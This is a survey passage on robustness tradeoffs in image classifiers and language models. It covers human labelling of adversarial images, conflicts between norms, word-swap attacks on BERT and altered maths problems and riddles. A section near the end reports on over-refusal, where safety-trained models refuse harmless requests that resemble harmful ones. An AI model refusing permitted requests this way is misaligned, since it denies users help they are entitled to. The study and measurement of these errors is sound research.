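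The human figure is not a fixed limit either, because it comes from attacks on one network. Attacks on a more robust network might alter more pictures in ways that people notice. Agreement within a few points still gives some support to the idea that altered labels cause part of the remaining error, but other causes could produce a similar plateau.

### Larger changes to ImageNet photographs

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) collected more extensive data on people's labels in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They attacked ResNet-50 networks by altering photographs from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, within ℓ2 limits of up to 30. People recruited online saw each altered image for 0.2 seconds and then chose one of the nine classes.

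Changes computed from an ordinary network hardly affected people at any of these sizes, but those from a network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 had a strong effect. At a size of 30, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target class, within the same limit, had no effect. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

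A change of ℓ2 length 30 is ten times the network's training radius and about five times the length of the largest change that RobustBench allows on ImageNet. Spread evenly, it alters each colour value by about 20 of the 255 steps. The result confirms that, for most photographs, a large enough ℓ2 radius includes pictures of other classes, which is the misalignment that Tramèr and colleagues illustrated with fruit. It is little evidence about the usual radii. Bartoldson and colleagues add that earlier attacks on ordinary networks had fooled people only when they had very little time to answer.

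Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second copy of the robust network. People needed changes about twice as large as the network did before their answers changed at the same rate. The robust network is still too sensitive along these directions, which is the opposite of excessive invariance. But the attack was designed to find directions that affect a network, so it would not find changes that people notice and networks ignore.

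Other evidence is thinner:

- Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, three times the usual radius, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.
- Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, attacked his own CIFAR-100 defence at 8/255 and showed two successful examples to a lecture audience. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the network that a house was now a road and a sea was now a mountain. Fort reports no counts and no control group.
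- *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 boats that gained wheel-like parts when an attack made an adversarially trained network call them cars. The paper does not report what people saw in them.

Fort's note also shows how easily such tests go wrong. In an earlier attack on the defence, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started each of up to 20 rounds from the previous altered picture instead of the original, so changes that should have stayed within 8/255 could grow to 160/255. They acknowledged the error. An experiment that claims a label changes within a given radius has to check the final distance from the original.

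### The missing experiment

All of these photograph studies start with pictures that fool a network and test whether they also fool people. A test for invariance errors has to start instead with pictures changed within the radius in ways that make people relabel them, then count how many robust networks keep the old label.

Bartoldson and colleagues did not ask people to label the 7,371 pictures on which their network kept its answer, which is where any invariance errors would be. Those labels would not have been enough anyway, because AutoAttack searches for changes that affect the network, and a failed search does not produce the change most likely to affect a person. An easy first step would be to show the 280 or so deceptive pictures to other robust networks. Any network that still gave the original label would disagree with most of the human raters.

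No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the MNIST experiment on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at the usual radii. Tramèr and colleagues suggested automating the experiment by using the gradients of a network trained at a small radius to blend one class into another. Gaziv and colleagues' targeted attack does essentially this, but they used it to study people, not to test robust networks for excessive invariance.

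Researchers still mostly choose radii by convention. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most datasets, "similar to all previous works", but 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, partly to avoid changing their true labels. The researchers based this choice on their own judgement of the images. People can see changes of the usual size. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), volunteers correctly identified altered pictures more than 80% of the time at 8/255, but noticing that an image has been altered is different from giving it a new label.

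According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes, beyond the fixed radius, that leave the true label the same, and the methods for measuring human responses to controlled changes have not yet been applied to these large changes.

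## When one kind of robustness weakens another

A useful classifier has to tolerate several kinds of harmless change, such as faint noise over the whole picture, a few altered pixels or a small rotation. Adversarial training covers only the kinds of change it searches for. Researchers can add more kinds to the search, but the resulting network is usually less robust to each one than a network trained on that kind alone. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in some tasks no classifier can withstand two kinds of small change at once.

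### A task in which two norms exclude each other

They used the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose again that one strong feature equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and that 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction.

An ℓ∞ change of 0.06 reverses the lean of every weak feature but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 change, whose size is the total of the absolute changes to all features, has the opposite effect. A change of size 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it moves the sum of the weak features by at most 2, and that sum is typically 300 away from zero.

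| Feature used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.06 | Robust accuracy, ℓ1 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.86% |

Which feature counts as fragile therefore depends on the norm. To prove that no classifier can combine the two strengths, Tramèr and Boneh compare two altered examples. The first has the label +1, and an ℓ∞ attack has reversed its weak features. The second has the label −1, and an ℓ1 attack has reversed its strong feature. In both, the strong feature now mostly points to +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. The two follow exactly the same distribution, so the classifier answers +1 equally often on each, and every such answer is right for the first and wrong for the second. The same holds with the labels swapped, so against these two attacks

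accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack + accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = 1.

Stronger attacks can only lower the sum of the two robust accuracies, so their average is at most 50%. A classifier that always gives the same answer reaches that average. People could not do better, because the same altered input can come from a +1 example through one attack and from a −1 example through the other, and robustness to both attacks would require giving it opposite labels.

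Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for rotations and shifts. These transformations leave the weak features statistically unchanged but move the strong feature to another position among them. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give the strong feature 49 possible positions. A classifier can ignore the strong feature and rely on the weak ones, but then ℓ∞ noise defeats it. The lower bound on the average error approaches 50% as the number of positions grows.

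### Training on one kind of change, another, or all

To measure this conflict in images, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against attacks in a single norm and in several norms at once. In joint training, each image is altered by whichever attack raises the loss most. The attack radii were 0.3 (ℓ∞), 10 (ℓ1) and 2 (ℓ2) on MNIST, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) and about 7.8 (ℓ1) on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the union accuracy, the share of 1,000 test images that a network labels correctly under every attack.

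| Dataset | Trained on | Standard accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unaltered pictures | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST | ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | All three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unaltered pictures | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
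| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

If robustness to one norm did not conflict with robustness to another, a single network could match the best network trained against each norm alone, and its union accuracy could reach 71.8% on MNIST and 66.2% on CIFAR-10. The jointly trained networks fell short of these figures by 19 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

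The conflict is much milder in photographs than in the artificial task. The two robust accuracies cannot add up to more than 100% in the artificial task, but they add up to 128% for the jointly trained CIFAR-10 network. Training on one norm also helped with the other, since the ℓ1 network had 53.4% robust accuracy in ℓ∞ and the ordinary network had none. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so the shortfall appears only on new pictures, as in ordinary adversarial training.

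The larger MNIST gap comes partly from the training method. The first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so a slight change to one of them barely affects the loss, and a gradient-based attack cannot identify which pixels to change. The network seemed to have 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with PGD, but an attack that uses only the network's predictions reduced this to 14.0%. The jointly trained networks learned the same thresholds, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used to train them mostly failed.

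Rotations and shifts gave similar results. An ℓ∞-trained MNIST network labelled only 0.2% of digits correctly under the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to three pixels. Joint training raised the union accuracy to 83.8%, compared with a ceiling of 91.4%. On CIFAR-10, joint training reached a union accuracy of 65.7%, compared with a ceiling of 71.0%.

Even a network that withstands each kind of change separately can fail when an attacker mixes them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a reduced rotation and shift with ℓ∞ noise at a correspondingly reduced radius, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy by only three more points on CIFAR-10, which fits their proof that for linear classifiers such mixtures are no stronger than the separate attacks. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity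 and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that its best jointly trained model was less robust than specialised models in all but one setting.

### Newer attempts to cover several norms

Models tuned for robustness in one norm tend to be less robust in others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models on several norms. Their average robust accuracy across norms was 12.3 points below their robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and their accuracy on the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. Models trained for ℓ∞ robustness were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

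Training on every norm takes a lot of computation, because each extra attack requires its own search for adversarial examples. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that need less computation. Some pick one attack at random for each step, and others more often pick the attacks against which the network is currently weakest.

Gains in union accuracy have been small so far. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image among several networks, reports 18.23% over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on CIFAR-100, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100 it reports 39.65%, up from 37.52%. Its standard accuracy there is 73.58%, so almost half of the images it labels correctly still fail under at least one norm. *S2O* (2026) claims the best union accuracy for a small CIFAR-10 network at two sets of radii, whose ℓ∞ limits differ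 by a factor of four. Comparisons between methods depend on the radii chosen, since a smaller radius in one norm makes the requirements easier to reconcile.

### Rotations against pixel noise

Tramèr and Boneh considered the worst small rotation. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead used random rotations of up to 180 degrees and measured how often a network's prediction stayed the same. Training on a wider range of rotations made predictions more stable under rotation but less stable under PGD. Adversarial training at larger radii made predictions less stable under rotation on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

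Their clearest MNIST figures call for caution. They report that a network trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees, without adversarial training, kept more than 80% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, where ordinary MNIST networks normally score 0%. The attack was probably too weak, or the pixels were scaled differently.

Their proof does not establish a conflict either. In its task, a random rotation reverses the weak features half the time, so these features carry no information about the label on rotated inputs. The best classifier for rotated inputs therefore uses only the strong feature, and this classifier also has the highest possible robust accuracy.

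Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, gave a better construction, in which the weak features form a pattern that shifts around but still indicates the label. If the strong feature is right with probability p, then

spatial accuracy ≤ (1 − robust accuracy) · p / (1 − p),

where spatial accuracy is the accuracy after a random shift of the pattern. With p = 0.6, a classifier with 50% robust accuracy has at most 75% spatial accuracy. With p = 0.95, the formula sets no limit until robust accuracy exceeds 94.7%. The bound follows from the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues proved.

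Their experiments also include training for both kinds of robustness. The table gives results for one CIFAR-10 architecture, with random rotations of up to 180 degrees and PGD attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on rotated pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| With rotated pictures | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
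| Adversarial, on rotated pictures | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| Adversarial, then with rotated pictures | 85.46% | 83.99% | 0.00% |
| With rotated pictures, then adversarial | 81.03% | 33.19% | 45.80% |
| Adversarial on rotated pictures, with both made harder in stages | 64.96% | 61.41% | 36.01% |

Training against adversarial attacks and rotations at once lowered robust accuracy by 12 points compared with adversarial training alone, and lowered accuracy on rotated pictures by 30 points compared with rotation training alone. Training for one and then the other left only the kind of robustness trained last. Raising the rotation range and the attack radius in stages gave the best balance, but the results were still far below those of networks trained for only one kind.

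Adversarial training alone barely changed accuracy on rotated pictures, which was already poor. The ordinary networks had no robustness at 8/255, so rotation training could reduce their robustness only at smaller distances. Kamath and colleagues found that, at those distances, the average change needed to alter the network's answer shrank as the range of rotations grew.

Invariance to rotations and shifts does not necessarily reduce standard accuracy. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) found that training for this invariance improved accuracy on unaltered SVHN house numbers, which appear at varying angles (*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*).

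### A dot that can be anywhere

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the conflict with two images, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey. If grey is 0, the first image has a single pixel of 1 and the second a single pixel of −1. A linear classifier that needs to handle only these two images can use the dots themselves, and an adversary then needs an ℓ2 change of length 1 to fool it.

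Singla and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot is, with pictures wrapping around at the edges, it can use only the sum of all the pixels. That sum is 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. In a 28-by-28 picture of a white dot, subtracting 1/784 from every pixel brings the sum to zero. The change has an ℓ2 length of only 1/28, about 0.036, and the picture still plainly shows a white dot. For a picture with d pixels the length is 1/√d, so larger pictures are easier to attack.

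A non-linear classifier can avoid the problem. One that compares the brightest pixel with the darkest and picks whichever is further from grey also ignores the dot's position, and fooling it takes a change of about 0.71 at any picture size. Shift invariance is therefore compatible with robustness here, but the networks did not learn such a rule. Singla and colleagues proved that a simple convolutional network of infinite width, which has shift invariance built in, learns the linear rule. Real convolutional networks were also fooled by changes of about 1/√d.

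Their cleanest test on real data used one convolutional architecture on MNIST and varied only the padding around the image. With more padding, the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, while robustness to PGD attacks fell. They also found that less shift-invariant designs, such as AlexNet and transformers, were more robust than ResNets on larger photographs. This is weaker evidence because the designs differ in many other ways.

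Shift invariance can raise or lower adversarial robustness, depending on the data. When Singla and colleagues built classes from sine waves of different frequencies, fooling the shift-invariant network took an average ℓ2 change of 0.272, compared with 0.129 for a fully connected one. When they used random patterns, it took 0.033 for the shift-invariant network and 0.113 for the fully connected one. Every shift of a sine wave is a combination of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, whereas the shifts of a random pattern spread in every direction and leave less room between the classes.

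### Privacy and robustness

Robustness can also conflict with requirements unrelated to invariance. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a network tries to reconstruct its training pictures, for example the face of a person it can recognise. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, compared defences against such attacks on face-recognition networks. They measured leakage as the share of reconstructed faces that a separate network matched to the right person.

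An undefended ResNet-152 had 88.2% leakage, 95.8% test accuracy and 89.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0005. The TL-DMI defence, which uses the private images only to fine-tune part of the network, reduced leakage to 19.0%, but it also reduced test accuracy to 91.1% and robust accuracy to zero.

Robust accuracy at three tiny radii and test accuracy together predicted leakage closely (R² of 0.93 to 0.95) across 18 networks. Each network was either undefended or had one of three defences meant to limit the information it holds about its training pictures. This result is a correlation, and the fit uses five adjustable parameters for only 18 networks. There are exceptions at individual radii, as two networks with the defence MID were more robust at 0.0025 than their undefended versions but leaked less. The relationship also disappears for defences that work by obstructing the attacker's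 search.

The radii are also very small. The largest one at which the networks' scores differed, 0.0025, is less than one brightness step. At the usual 8/255, every network scored 0%, with or without a defence. The results are better evidence of which features the networks use than of a practical loss of security.

Torp and colleagues propose that the defences push networks towards fragile features, which look like noise to people, so a reconstruction based on them shows no recognisable face. To test this, they added a second term to the training loss that trains the network on altered and relabelled pictures, much like those in the random-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained ten networks, using the extra term in a randomly chosen half, and it reduced leakage from 84% to 6.5%.

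Because the assignment was random, the extra term clearly caused the drop in leakage. It is less certain that fragile features explain the drop, since the term also teaches the network to ignore the visible content of the altered pictures. The experiment does not show that the older defences work in the same way, and the evidence for that is still the correlation. Torp and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that robust networks may expose more of their training data.

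## The same two errors in language models

Language models make sensitivity and invariance errors, as image classifiers do. The size of an edit to text has to be measured in words, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Replacing "maximum" with "minimum" alters one word and reverses a task, while rewriting every sentence may leave the meaning essentially the same. Researchers therefore usually define a list of permitted edits instead of a radius. They might swap words for synonyms and assume that the true label stays the same, or swap them for antonyms and assume that it changes.

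### One question, two edits

*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a language model, after training it to answer questions about a passage. In one passage, Spanish forces attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the attack, BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. Welbl and colleagues then replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer". The passage doesn't answer the new question, but BERT still answered "San Mateo", with a probability of 99%. This is an invariance error, which the paper calls undersensitivity.

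BERT would make a sensitivity error if it stopped answering "San Mateo" when the original question was slightly reworded. Earlier researchers had looked for such errors with edits as slight as replacing "Who is" with "Who's". *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) had already noted that reading models also make the opposite error of missing small edits that completely change a sentence's meaning.

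### How often reading models ignored an edit

Welbl and colleagues searched for such errors automatically by replacing names in a question with others of the same type, such as one country with another. They repeated this for up to six rounds and counted a success only if the model gave its original answer with a higher probability than before. The model had trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of them unanswerable, so it had learned to reply that a question has no answer.

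The largest search over name swaps succeeded on 54.7% of the questions BERT had answered. Swapping ordinary words for others of the same grammatical type succeeded on up to 95%, but many of the resulting questions were nonsense. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks of each kind and found that 84% of the name swaps and 51% of the word swaps were sensible questions that needed a different answer or had none. Multiplying these shares by the success rates gives an estimate of genuine errors on a little under half of the questions for either kind of edit. RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, failed on 34.5% under the name swaps.

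They then trained BERT on questions with swapped names, labelled as having no answer. This cut the error rate from 54.7% to 18.9% and left the overall score unchanged at 76.5 out of 100. But the score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while accuracy on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0% to 80.7%. The model had apparently become more likely to say that a question had no answer, even when it had one.

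### Training against synonyms

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested whether robustness to harmless edits makes a model miss meaningful ones, which Welbl and colleagues had not tested. It used two tasks in which the model compares a pair of sentences. In MNLI, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the other task, built from questions on Quora, it decides whether two questions are duplicates.

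BERT correctly classified as duplicates two Quora questions that asked, in slightly different words, about the difference between analog and digital systems. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in one question changed the classification, but replacing "difference" with "sameness" did not, even though the questions then had opposite meanings.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with synonyms during training and can certify robustness to such replacements. They compared it with ordinary training, A2T (a conventional form of adversarial training for text), and their own method, BAT. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

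| Training | MNLI, standard accuracy | MNLI, synonym attacks | MNLI, antonym attacks | Quora, synonym attacks | Quora, antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| BAT | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made BERT much more robust to synonym substitutions but more vulnerable to antonym substitutions on both tasks. With RoBERTa on MNLI, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between distance and true labels that Tramèr and colleagues described for images.

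The results for A2T complicate this explanation. A2T reduced synonym errors by 30% or more without increasing BERT's antonym errors, and it increased RoBERTa's antonym errors by only one or two percentage points. So the conflict appeared mainly with the method that reduced synonym errors most. The conflict also depended on the type of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, they found a conflict on the Quora questions but no significant one on MNLI.

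BAT adds a contrastive term to the ordinary loss. This term pulls the model's internal representation of a sentence towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. The better of its two forms is

max(0, d(x, synonym version) + m − d(x, antonym version)),

where d is a distance between representations and m is a margin, set to 1. If the synonym version is at a distance of 0.2 and the antonym version at 0.3, the penalty is 0.9. Moving them to 0.1 and 0.9 lowers it to 0.2.

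In the table, BAT made fewer errors of both kinds than ordinary training, but more than twice as many synonym errors as SAFER. Chen and colleagues describe BAT as a better compromise. The antonym figures are approximate because nobody checked each label. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says the weather is great and we should go out and have fun. Changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether the sentence implies that we should do something outdoors, so the old answer is still correct. BAT was trained on antonym swaps much like those in the test, so the results do not show that it would help with other changes of meaning.

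### Familiar problems with changed conditions

BERT and RoBERTa are old and small by current standards. Current large language models learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of text and are then trained to follow instructions. They have probably seen famous puzzles and textbook exercises many times, along with the solutions. Since 2025, several research groups have changed the conditions of such problems to test whether the models' answers change too.

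*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve mathematically trained PhD students wrote two variants of each problem, both with answers that differ from the original's. The simple variant needs the same method as the original, while the hard one needs a different method despite similar wording.

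| Model and version | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 groups of three, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people give presentations in a set order, and each must sit next to the one who presents before or after them. The person seated in the middle must then present second, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. It was right in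 half of its 20 attempts, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind.

The drop in accuracy doesn't measure invariance errors alone, because the hard variants also require harder mathematics. Only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers on them matched the original problem's answer. But a model can also apply the old method and get a new wrong number, so Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors by hand and attributed 40% to memorised methods or assumptions. If that share held for all 60, such errors would affect roughly 8% of all the problems and explain about half of the 16-point drop, though a sample of 20 is very small.

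Huang and colleagues also gave the models the original problem and its solution before asking the hard variant. With this added, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved, so its score did not change. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since answers vary between runs, but they also found cases where the worked solution misled models.

Longer reasoning before answering did not solve the problem in 2025. *Recitation over Reasoning* (April 2025) reports that accuracy often fell by more than 50% when researchers subtly changed the conditions of elementary-school problems. It fell by more than 60% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, two of the best reasoning models of the time, which did no better on the changed problems than models that answered without a long reasoning stage.

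In July 2025, Ismailov and Asanova studied both errors on programming tasks in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*. They edited 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and gave them to six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then ran the models' code on the original problems' tests, so code that passed still solved the original task.

In one experiment, Ismailov and Asanova swapped a pivotal word in each problem, such as "max" for "min". The models' code still solved the original problem 46% of the time. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as adapting to the change, but some of that code may have been wrong for both versions, since the models already failed 8–15% of the unedited problems.

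In another experiment, they deleted words step by step, and the code still passed in 85% of cases after they removed what they describe as 90% of the prompt. However, their methods section says each of up to ten steps removed 10% of the remaining words, which would leave about 35% of the prompt. Either way, the models seem to have relied on the descriptive function name. Replacing it with a neutral name lowered the pass rate from 85% to 65% after heavy deletion, and from 46% to 34% after word swaps. The descriptive name therefore helped the models cope with missing text but also made them miss a change of task.

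### Altered riddles in 2026

When an altered problem is harder than the original, a wrong answer may mean that the model failed to detect the change or that it could not solve the new problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using altered riddles that are easier than the originals. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

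Fascendini and colleagues made 30 such pairs and tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times on each item. They also tested 100 adults on six items each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and about 91% of their errors on them came from reasoning as if the trick were still there. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually avoided this, but every other model did it on more than a third of the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drops in score. The models were tested without extended reasoning and may do better with it.

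Fascendini and colleagues also found some evidence that memorization is a cause. They gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same failure in 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles, where models often gave stock solutions that no longer fitted.

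A model that recognises problems by their memorised wording can also make the opposite error. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tests models on classic probability paradoxes and on disguised versions with the same mathematical structure but a different story. The models were almost perfect on nearly all the classic versions, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. They failed to apply reasoning that was still correct, whereas in the riddles they repeated the old reasoning after the correct reasoning had changed. Neither study trained a model to resist small edits, so these errors do not come from robust training.

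### Refusing harmless requests

Companies train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. This training can also make them refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Suppose a model correctly refuses to explain how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. If someone changes the request to ask how to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally, the right response changes too, and a model that still refuses makes an invariance error.

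Whether over-refusal counts as an invariance error depends on the starting point, as it did for the combined pictures of Jacobsen and colleagues. If a model answers a harmless request but refuses it once someone adds an alarming word that does not change its purpose, the refusal is a sensitivity error. Complying with a harmful request because its wording has changed is also a sensitivity error.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured both errors before and after safety training. They took small public models whose earlier refusal training had been removed and trained them on a mix of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Depending on the version, the harmless requests were either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 requests made by removing the harmful part from the harmful training requests.

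| Model | Test | Before | After, general harmless examples | After, matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Complied with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refused harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refused school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Complied with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 90.67% | 0.45% | 4.85% |
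| Qwen2.5 7B | Refused harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench-Hard) | 10.39% | 99.55% | 51.55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refused school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 30.40% | 0% |

With general harmless examples, safety training almost eliminated harmful compliance, but it made the models refuse nearly every harmless request that looked harmful. Llama also refused almost all the school maths problems, so this training was far too crude for a company to use in a product. The matched examples eliminated refusals of maths problems and cut refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by about 40 to 50 points, but increased harmful compliance. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but none of these figures show that. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misjudge a partial or hedged answer.

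### Does over-refusal have the same cause?

Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "refusal triggers", the harmless parts of harmful training requests. In the filing-cabinet example, the words about stealing and the words about retrieving documents from an office both come before a refusal, so the model can learn to refuse in response to either.

They tested this by removing the harmful part of the training requests and rewording what was left to be less and less like the original. Llama refused about 3.6% of the harmless remainders before training and 71.4% after training that included some general harmless examples. After the same training, it refused 64.3% of the versions that had lost one detail and 45.4% of those that had lost several. In a separate test on the older Llama 2, the harmless requests it refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representation than those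 it answered.

The harmless words that trigger over-refusal fit the definition of an overly robust feature, because they predict "refuse" in the training data and remain after the edit that makes refusal wrong. Over-refusal therefore shares a mechanism with the errors of MNIST classifiers that learned features valid only within their dataset.

But safety training of this kind never uses refusal as the target for a harmless request, whereas adversarial training on images beyond the label-change distance uses some wrong labels. Over-refusal comes from how the model generalises, and training on harmless examples close to the harmful ones can reduce it, as the 248 matched requests partly did. Some conflict remained. When Xue and colleagues used less closely matched harmless examples, Llama refused 54.6% to 60.3% of a set of ordinary user requests instead of 21.1%, while its compliance with harmful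 requests fell from 7.95% to about 4%.

Safety training for models that reason at length shows a similar pattern. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares training methods on 500 harmless instructions and a set of harmful ones. Models trained with R2D, an existing method, refused most harmful requests but also many harmless ones. Those trained with SafeChain, another existing method, refused fewer harmless requests but had limited protection against harmful ones. The paper's own method balanced the two better, though models trained with it still refused a noticeable share of harmless requests in some settings.

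*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (May 2026), by contrast, audited 21 finished models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, did badly on both, refusing 40.7% of harmless requests and complying with 11.7% of harmful ones. With only 21 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The models also differ in their data, size and training, which could hide a conflict that appears when someone trains a single model to refuse more.

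## Methods that change the balance or the requirement

Some remedies for image classifiers keep the usual requirement of a constant answer within a fixed radius and look for a better balance between robust and standard accuracy. They address only the accuracy conflict, because a classifier that meets the requirement still makes invariance errors wherever the radius exceeds the label-change distance. Other remedies change the requirement itself, for example by giving each picture its own radius, and could in principle ease both conflicts. (Extra and generated training pictures leave the requirement as it is.)

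### Putting a weight on the boundary error

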